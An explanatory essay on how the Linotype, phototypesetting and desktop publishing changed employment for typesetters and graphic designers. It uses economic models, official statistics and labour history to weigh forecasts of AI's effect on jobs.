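# What desktop publishing and online design contests did to typesetters and designers, and what that says about AI and jobs

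## How a past technology can inform a forecast about jobs

Typesetting is the work of arranging letters into lines and pages for printing. For about five centuries it was a separate trade, done in metal and later on film. Graphic designers, whose profession is much younger, decided how the page should look. Desktop publishing spread from the mid-1980s and allowed both page layout and typesetting to be done on the same personal computer. Later technologies affected designers more directly. From the 2000s, websites ran design contests, in which many designers submit work and the client usually pays only the winner. Since 2022, generative AI has turned written descriptions into images, logos and layouts. Each change brought predictions that much of the work would disappear, and people now cite what followed as evidence about how many jobs AI will eliminate.

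Writers draw opposite conclusions about AI from the history of desktop publishing. Adobe Design's *Is design dead in the age of AI?* argues that "the history of design is the history of surviving tools," though it grants that routine production work is already going. Adobe Design's *Creativity is human* adds that desktop publishing created more demand for designers and illustrators. Adobe has an interest in this optimism because it sells software to designers, but people without that interest have reached the same view. In *New essay*, Fuller (2026) looks back on nearly twenty years in which Photoshop, website builders and logo services each seemed about to end the profession, and does not fear that AI will end it.

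The other lesson comes from the typesetters. In *Is Your Web Agency About to Go the Same Way as the Typesetters?*, Pootlepress (2023) put that question to people who build websites for a living. J. Dakota Brown, who studies the labor history of typography, points out that the International Typographical Union, then the longest-running union in the United States, closed in 1986, the year desktop computers gained high-resolution type. Costantini takes a middle position in *What Are You Doing, Dave?*, accepting that page layout programs did not replace graphic designers but seeing far more room for doubt about generative AI.

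Desktop publishing can be cited as a case of workers surviving a new technology or of workers being ruined by it. Both accounts have their facts roughly right, because they are about different people. The economist James Bessen summed up the change in *Toil and Technology* (2015) as "fewer typographers but more graphic designers". Anyone basing a forecast on this case has to say whose jobs are at issue, what would count as losing them, and which other cases are comparable.

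### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class, and it serves as the starting point of a forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster finds 20 occupations whose main task a new machine took over, and that employment fell by more than half within twenty years in 8 of them. The base rate is 8/20, or 40 percent. A colleague argues that graphic work is unusual and keeps only the 5 occupations connected with printing, 4 of which declined that much. Now the base rate is 80 percent. The printing occupations are more similar to the case being forecast, but with only 5 of them, reclassifying one changes the rate by 20 percentage points, compared with 5 points in the larger set.

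The forecaster then adjusts this starting probability using evidence about the current case. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds of decline by how much likelier the evidence is if a decline is coming than if it is not. If job advertisements drop twice as often before a steep decline as they do otherwise, a drop turns odds of 40 to 60 into 80 to 60, a probability of 57 percent. It turns odds of 80 to 20 into 160 to 20, or 89 percent. Two people can therefore agree about all the new evidence and still end up more than thirty points apart, only because they started from different historical comparisons.

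Published arguments about AI and work also differ in how wide a reference class they use, usually without giving a number. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) uses about the widest class available, the whole record of technological change, and finds no case of a new technology putting large numbers of people out of work for a long time. The article concedes that advances in AI could make such extrapolation obsolete. A more basic limit is that its finding covers the labor market as a whole, and a typesetter can lose a trade for good even in an economy with full employment. At the other extreme, Sigelman's *How the Internet Rewired Work* relies on one case, and expects AI to reshuffle work unevenly and in stages, as the internet did. That may be correct, but a reference class of one can only produce a base rate of 0 or 100 percent.

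### Four outcomes that people confuse

"Designers survived" could mean that the number of employed designers held up, that their pay did, that people kept commissioning design, or that those who were designers in 1985 were still making a living from it in 1995. These outcomes often move in different directions.

Employment and pay are the two measures that people most readily conflate. The number of graphic designers grew, but Bessen describes how the median designer's wage stagnated for thirty years while the best-paid tenth pulled ahead. One reason employment and pay can diverge is which part of a job the machine takes over. MIT News reports that the columnist Tim Harford, drawing on research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, asked whether AI will do the most highly skilled part of your job or the low-skill remainder that you never managed to get rid of. If it does the skilled part, more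 people can do what is left, and their competition can hold pay down even while employment rises.

The volume of work in a field can also grow while the people who used to do it lose out. Janne Moren made this point about desktop publishing in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) posted on his blog. In Moren's account, most designers had earned their everyday income from flyers, restaurant menus, wedding invitations and price lists, and that work went to unskilled people with computers and never came back. A large fraction of designers lost their main source of income, but Moren says the field thrives today. This is a recollection without figures, but it describes a mix of growth and loss that a graph of total employment would not show.

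An occupation's fate is a worse guide to people's careers than to any other outcome. Between 1910 and 1940, mechanical switching put American telephone operators, most of them young women, out of work. Forklightning's *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work* reports that later cohorts of young women found other jobs, especially as typists and secretaries, and so were not harmed. Workers can also suffer while their industry grows. Brown recounts that the Linotype, a machine that cast whole lines of type, helped newspapers grow enormously, while thousands of older or more narrowly trained hand compositors "fell through the cracks".

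### Tasks, occupations and partial automation

A task is one piece of work, such as setting a line of type. An occupation is a group of tasks that statisticians count as one job. Much confusion about automation comes from conflating the two, because machines take over tasks but people worry about occupations.

Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, treats the time a worker needs for one unit of service as the sum of the times for each task in it. A brochure might take ten hours: five to set the type, three to lay out the pages and two to deal with the client. Software that cuts the typesetting time to zero would reduce the total to five hours and so double productivity. After that, productivity could rise further only if another tool shortened the layout or client work. This is partial automation, in which machines do some tasks and people do the rest. Complete automation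 would bring all the task times to zero.

Only complete automation guarantees that jobs disappear. By the end of the nineteenth century, power looms had cut the work in each yard of cloth by 98 percent, but there were more weavers than before. Complete automation has also been rare. Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 census forward to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. Others disappeared because demand for the service went away, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because another technology made the service obsolete, as with telegraph operators.

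That count is less reassuring than it seems, because an occupation can lose most of its workers without being counted as completely automated, as typesetting did. Bessen was also writing in 2016 about computers that mostly followed explicit rules, and he acknowledged that later AI might automate whole jobs.

### A simple model of productivity and employment

Whether partial automation adds jobs or removes them depends largely on how customers respond to a lower price. A small model makes this exact. Let Q be the quantity of work that customers buy, A the quantity that one worker produces, and L the number of workers. Then

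L = Q / A.

Assume that labor is the only cost, that the wage w stays fixed, and that competition passes every saving on to the customer. The price P of a unit of work is then the wage divided by productivity:

P = w / A.

The price elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If e is the same at every price, demand has the form

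Q = k · P^(−e),

where k stands for the size of the market. Putting the price into the demand equation gives Q = k · w^(−e) · A^e. Dividing by A gives

L = k · w^(−e) · A^(e−1).

With k and w fixed, employment changes in proportion to A^(e−1). If e is above 1, higher productivity creates jobs in the occupation, and if e is below 1, it destroys them. Here is what happens when productivity doubles:

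| Elasticity e | Price | Quantity of work | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | down 50% | up 183% | up 41% |
| 1.0 | down 50% | up 100% | unchanged |
| 0.5 | down 50% | up 41% | down 29% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 41 percent more work and 29 percent fewer people produce it. Someone looking only at output would miss the job losses. Wages are the only cost here, so total spending on the work equals the total wage bill. Jobs therefore grow exactly when customers spend more in total after the price falls.

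The further automation goes, the more the elasticity matters. Removing 98 percent of the labor in a yard of cloth raises A fiftyfold. That would multiply employment by about seven if the elasticity were 1.5, and divide it by about seven if it were 0.5. Bessen attributes the growth in weaving jobs to highly elastic demand for cloth. The formula fails at complete automation because, as A grows without limit, an elasticity above 1 implies ever more workers in an occupation that no longer needs any. Bessen's model assumes that productivity stays finite.

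The value of e can also change over time. When shirts get cheaper, people who own two will buy more, but most people who own forty won't. The Financial Times' *What the AI ‘jobpocalypse’ narrative misses*, a column by John Burn-Murdoch, cites Bessen for the view that demand for most manufactured goods is now largely satisfied, so productivity gains in manufacturing tend to cut employment. American manufacturing jobs fell from 19.5 million in July 1979 to 12.6 million in March 2026, according to GlobeSt's *Why AI Won't Automatically Trigger a White Collar Job Collapse* (2026), though foreign competition accounts for some of that. In web development, productivity rose a lot, but demand rose faster. Anyone who applies the model to design has to guess how far demand for logos and brochures has been satisfied, on a scale from cloth in 1830 to cloth today.

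The size of the market, k, can also change, and the case of bank tellers shows how much that matters. Bessen used tellers in 2015 as an example of an occupation that had survived automation. Cash machines cut the staff of an average urban branch from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004, but banks opened 43 percent more urban branches, so about 93 percent of the original jobs remained. The Financial Times column credits the writer David Oks with the observation that mobile banking later displaced tellers in a way the cash machine had not, because customers no longer needed to visit a branch. In the model's terms, most teller jobs survived the rise in A, but the occupation declined when k fell.

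For typesetters, the model's largest omission is that work can move from one occupation to another. The model contains only one occupation, so its members get all the work customers order. But when designers got better tools, they began to set type themselves, so typesetters could lose jobs even if demand for typeset pages was highly elastic. Spreadsheets had a similar effect in accounting, which the same column describes as a catastrophe for bookkeeping clerks and a boom for accountants and analysts. Bessen's full model accounts for this with a second elasticity, which measures how easily firms replace one occupation's services with another's.

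### How the United States counts occupations

Testing any of this requires a count of typesetters and designers over several decades, and the American figures come from three sources that do not quite match. The census recorded people's occupations every ten years until 2000, and the annual American Community Survey has since taken over. The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, also records occupations, but it covers only about 60,000 households, so an occupation with 30,000 members may be represented by roughly ten people a month. Finally, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys employers about how many people they have on the payroll in each occupation and what those people earn.

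The employer survey is much larger, but it misses freelancers, who matter a good deal in design. The household surveys include freelancers but classify people by their main job, so someone who makes deliveries for thirty hours a week and enters logo contests for ten counts as a driver. The employer survey counts jobs rather than people, so a designer with two part-time employers appears in it twice. For its ten-year projections, the BLS takes employees from the employer survey and the self-employed from a household survey. Bessen used census samples, which cover the self-employed, but excluded those workers, so the paper's results describe only designers with an employer.

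Changes in the categories are a bigger problem for long comparisons. Until new codes came into use between 2018 and 2020, the household surveys grouped graphic designers with fashion, floral and interior designers. The same revision gave website and digital interface designers their own category among the computer occupations. A person who laid out brochures in 1995 and websites in 2020 could therefore drop out of the count of graphic designers without changing profession. When an occupation becomes small enough, the census merges it into a broader group, so it disappears from the tables while some people are still doing the work.

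Bessen built a panel of 317 occupations with consistent definitions from 1980 to 2013, which meant dropping 24 that did not appear in every year. Those 24 held less than 3 percent of the workers, and a check with 450 narrower categories for 2000 to 2013 gave broadly similar results. The omission matters little for the economy as a whole, but it is more of a problem for a study of trades that a technology created or wiped out, because such a panel leaves out occupations that appear or disappear partway through.

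None of these sources follows the same person for long. The Current Population Survey comes closest, but it interviews a household over a span of sixteen months at most. Historians can trace earlier workers by matching names from one census to the next, but the National Archives releases individual census records only 72 years after the count. It will release the records from 1980, the last census before desktop publishing, in 2052.

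## Typesetting machines before the desktop computer

Machines changed typesetting twice before designers got personal computers. The Linotype, which spread from the late 1880s, let one worker set as much type as four had set by hand, yet the trade grew. Computer-controlled phototypesetting, which newspapers adopted between the 1960s and the 1980s, put their typesetters out of work. The history of typesetting therefore offers precedents for both optimism and pessimism about AI and jobs, and a forecaster needs to know why the two outcomes differed.

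### The Linotype

Until the 1880s, compositors set newspapers much as sixteenth-century printers had set books. They took metal letters one at a time from a case, lined them up in a hand-held tray and added spaces until each line was the right width. After printing, someone had to sort every letter back into its case, a job known as distribution. The need for distribution held back the first typesetting machines. Some of them worked three times as fast as a very fast hand compositor, according to History of Information's *Why Linotype Succeeded*, but they saved money only if youths or women did the distribution for low wages, which the London Society of Compositors never tolerated. A trade article of the period on the Today in Science History site calls most of these machines "utterly worthless for practical use".

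The Linotype, which a New York daily first used in 1886, meant that printers no longer had to sort used type back into its case by hand. When the operator pressed a key, a small brass mold of that letter dropped into a row. Wedges between the words spread the row to the full width of the column, and the machine forced molten metal against the molds to cast the line as a single bar. It then returned the molds to their places for reuse. After printing, the bars went back into the melting pot.

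Printers measured output in ems, squares of type as wide as they are high. Barnett (1926), in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, put the Linotype's rate at between 4,000 and 6,000 ems an hour, while hand compositors averaged no more than 1,000. Linotype production in the United States and Canada stayed below 70 machines a year through 1891 and reached 1,076 in 1895. By the start of 1904, about 7,500 Linotypes were running in the two countries.

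Observers expected heavy job losses. The British socialist Edward Aveling, writing about the Linotype in April 1890, called the displacement of labor by any great new machine "absolutely inevitable". Printers also worried that employers would give the keyboards to typists or other lower-paid workers and exclude printers from the work altogether.

Barnett estimated that the machines could have replaced 36,000 hand compositors by 1904. He assumed that each of the 7,500 machines did the work of four people, for a total of 30,000. He raised the total to 45,000 because many machines ran for more than one shift, with about one and a half operators per machine. He then took off a fifth because operators worked eight hours a day and hand compositors had worked ten. The 1900 census counted 15,875 women as printers and compositors, about 15 percent of the total. That implies a trade of roughly 106,000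 people, so the machines could do the work of about a third of them.

Actual job losses were much smaller. In 1895 the New York union's secretary reported on 15 offices that had installed 293 Linotypes. The offices had employed 1,512 printers before installing the machines and 968 afterwards, a drop of 36 percent, or fewer than two jobs per machine. Many hand compositors had moved to the Linotype keyboards, where they were still slow, averaging 3,445 ems an hour.

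The worst years for printers were 1894 to 1896, when the machines arrived during a depression. Nobody counted the unemployed printers, and Barnett declined to estimate their number, though the small union of German-language printers had a fifth of its members out of work in October 1893. From 1897, in Barnett's judgment, growing demand more than made up for the labor the machines saved. Newspapers that had bought ready-made columns of text to avoid the cost of hand setting went back to setting their own. Editors more freely threw out type that had already been set. Above all, publishers competed by making their papers bigger.

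Setting a page takes the same labor whether the newspaper prints a thousand copies or a hundred thousand. If publishers had used the savings from cheaper typesetting to cut prices and sell more copies of the same paper, Barnett observed, the extra work would have gone to the people running the presses. Typesetters gained because publishers used the savings to add pages, so their jobs depended only indirectly on how readers responded to cheaper newspapers.

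### How printers kept control of the machines

The International Typographical Union decided to accept the Linotype while fewer than 100 were in use. Its 1888 convention advised local unions to seek union operators for the machines, paid the same as hand compositors, and from 1889 a binding rule reserved the machines for trained printers. In 1891 the union called for hourly or weekly pay instead of piece rates, and for a working day of at most eight hours. It repealed both demands as national rules in 1893, but nearly all local agreements followed them.

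The locals then had to make sure their members could do the work. They negotiated lower wages, called "learners' scales," for the weeks when a hand compositor was learning the keyboard, so that employers would retrain their own staff instead of bringing in experts from other cities. Several large locals bought or rented machines for members to practice on. The union also kept apprentices off the Linotype almost entirely until 1903, because young people learned it faster than the men whose jobs were at risk.

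The union resisted competing with the machine on price. Its president calculated that hand compositors would have to cut their rates by 40 to 60 percent to match the machine, and almost any unskilled job would then pay better. Some displaced compositors still formed partnerships that sold hand-set type to publishers below the union rate.

By 1904 union members held more than 92 percent of the machine jobs, according to the union's own count, which probably missed some non-union shops. Samuel Gompers, who led the American Federation of Labor, credited the union's strength. Barnett thought that explanation incomplete, because non-union offices could hire anyone and they hired printers too. Employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up. A Linotype cost about the same to own and maintain whether its operator was fast or slow, so a fast one was worth the wages, and nearly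 everything a hand compositor knew was still useful at the keyboard. In Barnett's view, the union's achievement was to win its members the chance to show that they were the best people for the job.

Not all of them could take that chance. The unemployed were mainly older men who could not reach the required speed and had spent their careers setting plain text. Some moved to small towns that the machine had not reached, and others left printing. Brown described these men as falling through the cracks. Women also did badly. They were about 15 percent of printers and compositors in 1900 but only 5 percent of machine operators in 1904.

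### Hours, pay and numbers by about 1910

The operators' biggest gain was shorter hours. Newspaper compositors had usually worked ten hours a day or more, but by 1904 Barnett estimated that between 80 and 90 percent of union operators had a maximum week of 48 hours. Publishers conceded this with little resistance. They needed the most typesetting capacity just before the paper went to press, and cheap composition let them meet that need without keeping everyone for a long day.

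In the ten largest American cities, machine operators in 1904 were paid about 20 percent more an hour than hand compositors had been in 1891. They worked two hours less a day, so their daily pay was about the same. The comparison assumes that a hand compositor set 1,000 ems an hour, uses union minimum rates and does not adjust for changes in the cost of living. It probably understates the operators' gain, because many earned more than the minimum and had steadier work. But operators agreed that the new job was far more exhausting.

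A later government series, in *Union Wages and Benefits* (Barsky and Kelinson, 1982), continues past 1910 but combines all the unionized printing trades. Its index of union wage rates at newspapers rose by about 17 percent between 1907 and 1912, while weekly hours fell by only 1 percent. Weekly hours fell by 6 percent in book and general printing, where they had been longer.

Employment is harder to establish. Barnett reports that the total number of skilled workers in the trade rose steadily while the Linotype was coming in, but gives no annual count. The census does not provide one either, because it classified occupations in less detail before 1910, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation Statistics 1870-1930* explains. For the whole printing and publishing industry, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Outlook in Printing Occupations* (1953) gives about 200,000 production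 jobs in 1899 and more than 350,000 in 1929. Those totals include press operators and bookbinders, so they do not show how much of the growth went to typesetters. The same handbook estimates that at least 100,000 people still worked as hand compositors and typesetters around 1950. By then, many of them set only headlines by hand and otherwise assembled pages from machine-set type.

It would be a mistake to treat the Linotype as typical even of its own era. Barnett compared it with three other machines that took over skilled work:

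| Machine | Hand workers matched by one operator | Use of the old skill on the machine | Production | Skilled workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | 4 | Nearly all of it | Rose, partly because type was cheaper | Number rose |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine | 4 | Some | Rose, mostly for other reasons | Number rose |
| Stone planer | 8 | Some, but few stonecutters ran planers | Did not rise | About half displaced by 1915 |
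| Owens automatic bottle machine | 18 | Almost none | Doubled from 1905 to 1914, mostly for other reasons | Fell from 9,000 to 4,000 between 1905 and 1917 |

Pneumatic tools and diamond saws contributed to the stonecutters' losses. Still, two of the four trades shrank badly, and the Linotype was the only machine for which Barnett could confidently attribute a large increase in production to the lower cost. One reason is that a machine cuts labor by a larger percentage than it cuts the price, since the price also has to cover materials and the machine itself. Suppose wages make up half the price of a product and a machine removes three quarters of the labor. Even if the machine is free, the price falls by only 37.5 percent, but sales would have to quadruple to keep everyone employed, which requires an elasticity of about 3. The simple model's break-even elasticity of 1 applies only when labor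 is the entire cost.

### Phototypesetting and the second typing

The BLS handbook also used the Linotype as a precedent when it discussed the Fotosetter, an early machine that set type photographically. It predicted that such devices would limit the number of printing jobs but might also encourage greater use of printing, as the Linotype had. Over the long run, it forecast a slight, gradual increase in printing employment. For hand compositors it predicted a slow decline with few layoffs, and it gave those already in the occupation a good chance of keeping their jobs indefinitely.

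A phototypesetter exposes the image of each letter on photographic film or paper instead of using metal type. Workers paste the developed columns onto a page, then photograph the page to make the printing plate. A computer connected to the phototypesetter can calculate where each line should end and how widely to space the words, which had taken compositors years to learn.

At first, a reporter typed a story on paper, an editor marked changes in pencil, and a typesetter typed the whole story again into the typesetting machine. Punched paper tape removed part of that repetition as early as the 1950s. A news agency could type a stock-market table once and send the tape to many newspapers, where it drove their Linotypes automatically. In the 1970s newspapers began to give reporters terminals connected to the typesetting computer. The editor corrected the reporter's text on a screen and the phototypesetter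 turned it into finished columns, so nobody had to retype the story.

*Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft* (Wallace and Kalleberg, 1982) traces large printing firms' adoption of this equipment to a steady decline in profit margins after the Second World War.

### New York, 1962 to 1978

New York's newspaper printers belonged to Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, which had a virtual veto over automation, according to *Working Class New York* (Freeman, 2000). Even the foremen were members. A long-standing rule let printers reset advertisements and tables that arrived already typeset. Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012) puts the cost to publishers at $1.2 million a year.

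On December 8, 1962, the local struck four newspapers, and the owners of the other papers locked out their staff. The dispute lasted 114 days and involved about 17,000 employees, including press operators, reporters and elevator operators. The publishers wanted to use agency tape for financial tables and offered a raise of $9.20 a week. The printers' leader, Bertram Powers, had lowered his demand to $38 by the time talks broke off. He also wanted a 35-hour week and a common expiry date for all the newspaper unions' contracts. The settlement gave the printers $12.63, slightly shorter hours and the common date. The publishers got the right to use tape within strict limits, on condition that they laid nobody off because of it and shared the savings.

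By May 1967 only three of the seven major dailies were left. Vanity Fair holds that the strike helped close the other four, and it certainly hurt them. The Herald Tribune came back with 92,000 fewer readers a day and a payroll more than a million dollars higher. But before the strike, radio and television were already taking advertising from newspapers and several of the papers were weak, so nobody can say how many of the jobs would have lasted without it.

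The surviving publishers made little progress with automation for a decade. The Times had first planned to switch to computers in 1964, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*. In 1965 the publishers gave the printers an explicit veto over new automation equipment and soon regretted it, according to Time's *Newspapers*. Time's *Unions* reports that the New York Post gave up on a typesetting computer when the union asked for half the savings in wages.

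The printers lost their power in May 1974, when the Daily News found it could print two million copies a day without them. That July, their union local signed an eleven-year contract with the News and the Times. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* counts 1,785 printers and full-time substitutes under the agreement, 810 of them at the Times. All were guaranteed jobs for life. In exchange, management could automate without limit, ignore seniority when assigning and retraining people, abolish old work rules and leave vacancies unfilled. Printers who agreed to retire got a $2,500 bonus, but everyone received six months of paid leave, which was worth more, so a printer with a guaranteed job had little reason to leave early.

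The Times used 160 Linotypes until July 2, 1978, when it set an issue on them for the last time. Freeman writes that within a few years the new equipment had turned composing rooms into "ghost towns". The national union survived only by merging into the much larger Communications Workers of America.

The agreement worked for the printers. Freeman considers it a magnificent achievement that a generation of them kept their security and dignity while the occupation nearly vanished. In 2012, one person with a 1974 guarantee was still on the Times payroll. But neither Freeman nor Vanity Fair reports how many took the bonus, how many stayed, or what work those who stayed were doing ten years later.

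Union pay rates at newspapers also lagged only modestly, even though one of the industry's main trades was disappearing. Barsky and Kelinson found that these rates rose by 8.7 percent a year in the two years to September 1980, compared with 9.7 percent for union workers in general. The newspaper figure again covers all the printing trades.

### Wapping, 1986

Printers in London got much harsher terms. In January 1986 the print unions at News International, Rupert Murdoch's British newspaper company, went on strike after talks about a new plant in Wapping, east London, failed. The company dismissed the strikers, about 5,500 people, and moved its four national newspapers to Wapping. Journalists there typed their stories straight into the typesetting system, and members of the electricians' union ran the plant. The strikers picketed the plant for a year before giving up in February 1987. They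 received compensation but did not get their jobs back. Much of the 5,500 total was clerical, press and distribution workers, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 1,785 printers in New York.

### Why the two cases differed

Demand for print explains part of the difference. The Linotype arrived while newspapers were expanding, and cheaper type helped them grow faster. The number of daily papers in New York later fell, from 19 in the 1920s to seven in 1962 and three by 1967. But weak demand cannot be the main reason that newspapers stopped needing typesetters, because the Daily News was selling two million copies a day when it found that it could do without them.

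Which task the machine took over mattered more. The Linotype cut the time needed to set 1,000 ems from an hour to about fifteen minutes, but a typesetter still had to operate it. If publishers wanted four times as much type, they needed as many typesetters as before. The reporter's terminal cut the typesetter's time on a news story to almost nothing, because the reporter had to type the story anyway. A newspaper could then double its pages without giving typesetters any more typing. For a while, typesetters still pasted up pages and prepared advertisements, but those tasks had only ever occupied part of the composing room's staff.

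This also explains why the union gained so much more by bargaining in the 1890s. It was then asking employers to hire the people who ran the machine best, which was mostly in the employers' interest. By the 1960s it was asking them to pay for typing they no longer needed. It could enforce that demand only while a strike stopped the presses, and the new equipment also let employers keep printing during a strike.

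The later disputes still made a big difference to individual printers. Newspapers in New York and at Wapping used much the same technology and ended up with hardly any typesetters, but the New York printers stayed on the payroll until retirement, while those in the Wapping dispute lost their jobs within days. Strikes and vetoes in New York also delayed the change by about ten years, from the Times's first plan to the 1974 contract, which was long enough for a printer who was 55 in 1964 to finish a career.

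The guarantees shut out younger printers, because the local had let the newspapers leave vacancies unfilled. Those who would have entered the trade in the late 1970s had to find other work. Nobody recorded them as displaced, since they had never held the jobs, so they do not appear in any of these figures.

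## Typesetters and prepress workers after desktop publishing

By the mid-1980s, phototypesetting had emptied many newspaper composing rooms, but advertising agencies, magazines and company design departments still bought their type from specialist shops. With desktop publishing, these customers learned to set type themselves.

### How a page was made before 1985

A designer began with a sketch, often colored with markers, and showed it to the client. Once the client approved it, the designer counted the characters in the manuscript to estimate how much space the text would take. The designer then wrote the typeface, size and line width in the margin and sent the manuscript to the typesetter, who keyed in the text and returned it as long strips of photographic paper. Someone then cut up the strips and stuck them onto a board in the positions the designer had drawn, a job called paste-up. The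 printer photographed the finished board and used the film to make the printing plate.

Most pages went through these steps more than once, since a headline might run a word too long or a client might change a price. The designer marked the change and sent the page back to the typesetter, who set a new strip for someone to paste over the old one. The printer made a last proof from the film, and a change at that stage meant redoing the film as well.

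Typesetters made much of their money from these changes. According to CreativePro's *More Print Than Not* (2006), a column for the printing trade, good printers had clients sign the proofs at every stage so that they could charge for later changes. Some older typographers admitted in private that alterations brought in half of their billings and were the most profitable part of the business. That figure is an unaudited recollection, but it helps explain why the new software did typesetters so much damage.

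### The Macintosh, PostScript, the LaserWriter and PageMaker

Four products released in 1984 and 1985 let one person do most of this work at a desk. Apple's Macintosh drew letters and pictures on its screen as graphics, so it could show a page roughly as it would print. On many earlier typesetting terminals, operators saw text mixed with formatting codes and had to wait for the paper to come out to see the result. PageMaker, a program from Aldus, let the user place text and pictures on the on-screen page. If the user narrowed a column, the text rearranged itself to fit.

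Adobe's PostScript is a programming language for describing pages. It stores each letter as an outline of lines and curves, which the printer converts into dots as fine as it can produce. Apple's LaserWriter, an office printer that cost about $7,000, had PostScript built in and printed 300 dots per inch.

That was good enough for a newsletter but visibly coarse in a magazine. But the same file also worked on a professional phototypesetter with a PostScript converter, which could produce more than 1,200 dots to the inch. A designer could check the page on the office printer, take the disk to a typesetting shop and get back high-quality type with the same line breaks. The shop still sold time on an expensive machine, but it no longer sold typing, spacing or corrections.

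### Why designers took over the typesetting

Bessen attributes the shift to revisions. When designers could change a page on the screen and see the result immediately, it made sense for them to run the software themselves instead of sending instructions to someone else. In the 1980s, Bessen wrote a desktop publishing program that showed pages on the screen as they would print, according to Boston University School of Law's *Automation Doesn’t Mean Automatic Unemployment*.

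An example with invented numbers illustrates how strong this incentive could be. Suppose a typesetter can make a correction in 5 minutes and a designer using PageMaker needs 15. If the typesetter does it, the designer still spends 20 minutes marking up the page, sending it out and checking the new strip, which arrives the next day. A designer who makes the correction instead saves 5 minutes, the typesetter's fee and a day's wait, despite taking three times as long as the typesetter. These savings would hardly justify buying the computer and learning to use it for a job with one round of changes, but they might for a job with eight.

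Designers therefore didn't have to become as good as typesetters to replace them. Cheaper typesetting couldn't save the trade, as it had after the Linotype, because designers no longer needed to order typesetting.

According to the CreativePro column, a large New York advertising agency said in 1990 that it had saved $100,000 in typesetting costs in its first year with desktop publishing. Competition between designers also encouraged the switch. Designers who brought nearly finished-looking pages to a pitch seemed more skilled and committed than rivals with marker drawings, and some won work because of it.

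The other prepress tasks followed over the next two decades. Preparing color photographs required specialists for a while, partly because the equipment was expensive. According to the column, a $1,000 scanner in 2006 was far more capable than a $200,000 one from 1980. Better versions of the image programs Photoshop and Illustrator arrived around 1990. By the mid-2000s, much of the industry sent page files straight to a machine that made the plate, which eliminated the film and the work of assembling it.

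Typesetters had used computers for years before designers did, but this did not protect their jobs. Bessen found a similar pattern across American occupations between 1980 and 2013. An average level of computer use in an occupation was associated with employment growth of about 1.7 percent a year in that occupation. But an occupation grew more slowly when other workers in its industry used computers more, and after accounting for this, the gain was only about 0.45 percent a year. These correlations do not prove that computers caused either effect, but there is a clear account of how the work moved in typesetting.

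### How many typesetters were left

No single official category covers typesetting from the 1970s to the present. For 1986, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1987) split typesetters among three occupational groups: 30,000 skilled compositors under precision production workers, 37,000 people running typesetting machines under machine operators, and 29,000 people typing text into typesetting systems under clerical workers. Counting only the skilled compositors would have missed more than two thirds of the 96,000 total.

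Later figures cover all prepress work. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*, the category includes typesetting, layout, paste-up, camera work, scanning, photoengraving and the assembly of film for plates. Adding the 77,000 lithographic and photoengraving workers in 1986 to that year's 96,000 typesetters gives the nearest equivalent, 173,000. That is probably a little low, because the 1986 table omits occupations with fewer than 25,000 workers.

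The definition of prepress workers changed again in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. It now described them as people who format and proof text and images "submitted by designers and clients", and who may also make plates. It no longer included paste-up or film assembly.

| Year | Who is counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| About 1950 | Hand compositors and typesetters | At least 100,000 |
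| 1986 | Compositors, typesetting machine operators and composing keyers | 96,000 |
| 1986 | The same, plus lithographic and photoengraving workers | 173,000 |
| May 2005 | Prepress workers, older definition | 72,050 |
| May 2011 | Prepress workers, newer definition | 43,430 |
| May 2020 | Prepress workers, newer definition | 28,010 |
| May 2025 | Prepress workers, newer definition | 23,840 |

The figure for about 1950 is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1953 handbook, and the last two counts are from its pages for 2020 and Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). The number of prepress workers fell by about 86 percent from 1986 to 2025. The figures from 2005 onward leave out the self-employed, whom the 1986 figures include, but this makes little difference. A separate count for 2025 that includes them is 24,700, less than 1,000 above the count without them.

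Job printers, who handle both prepress and presswork, usually in small shops, are a bigger source of uncertainty. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Prepress Technicians and Workers* reports 71,000 prepress workers and 48,000 job printers in 2006. Even counting every job printer as a prepress worker, the total of 119,000 would be 31 percent below the 1986 figure, which doesn't include job printers as a group.

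The monthly household survey provides a second series, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time*. It shows 57,000 full-time employees in prepress in 2000 and 6,000 in 2025, but it also shows the number doubling to 27,000 in 2019 and falling to 12,000 a year later. Real employment did not swing like this; the survey's sample is too small for an occupation of this size.

Averaged over three-year periods to reduce noise, full-time prepress employment fell from about 53,000 in 2000–2002 to 30,000 in 2010–2012 and 10,000 in 2023–2025, a drop of roughly 80 percent. The single-year figure of 6,000 for 2025 is almost certainly too low. Data USA's *Prepress technicians & workers* gives a workforce of 19,371 for 2024, which is much closer to the employer survey.

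The employer survey also suggests that the decline has slowed. The estimate on the Bureau of Labor Statistics website in 2024 was 23,590, slightly below the May 2025 figure.

### What the government expected

In 1987, two years after PageMaker was released, the Bureau projected that skilled compositors would be among the country's twenty fastest-declining occupations, but that typesetting as a whole would grow.

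| Occupation | 1986 | Projected for 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled compositors and typesetters | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| Typesetting machine operators | 37,000 | 36,000 |
| Composing keyers | 29,000 | 43,000 |
| Total | 96,000 | 104,000 |

These are the middle of the Bureau's three projections, and even the lowest had 100,000 people in the three occupations by 2000. The article attributed the expected 51 percent rise in keyers to the growing use of computerized typesetting. The forecast allowed for employers using computers to replace skilled compositors with typists, but not for customers doing the typing themselves.

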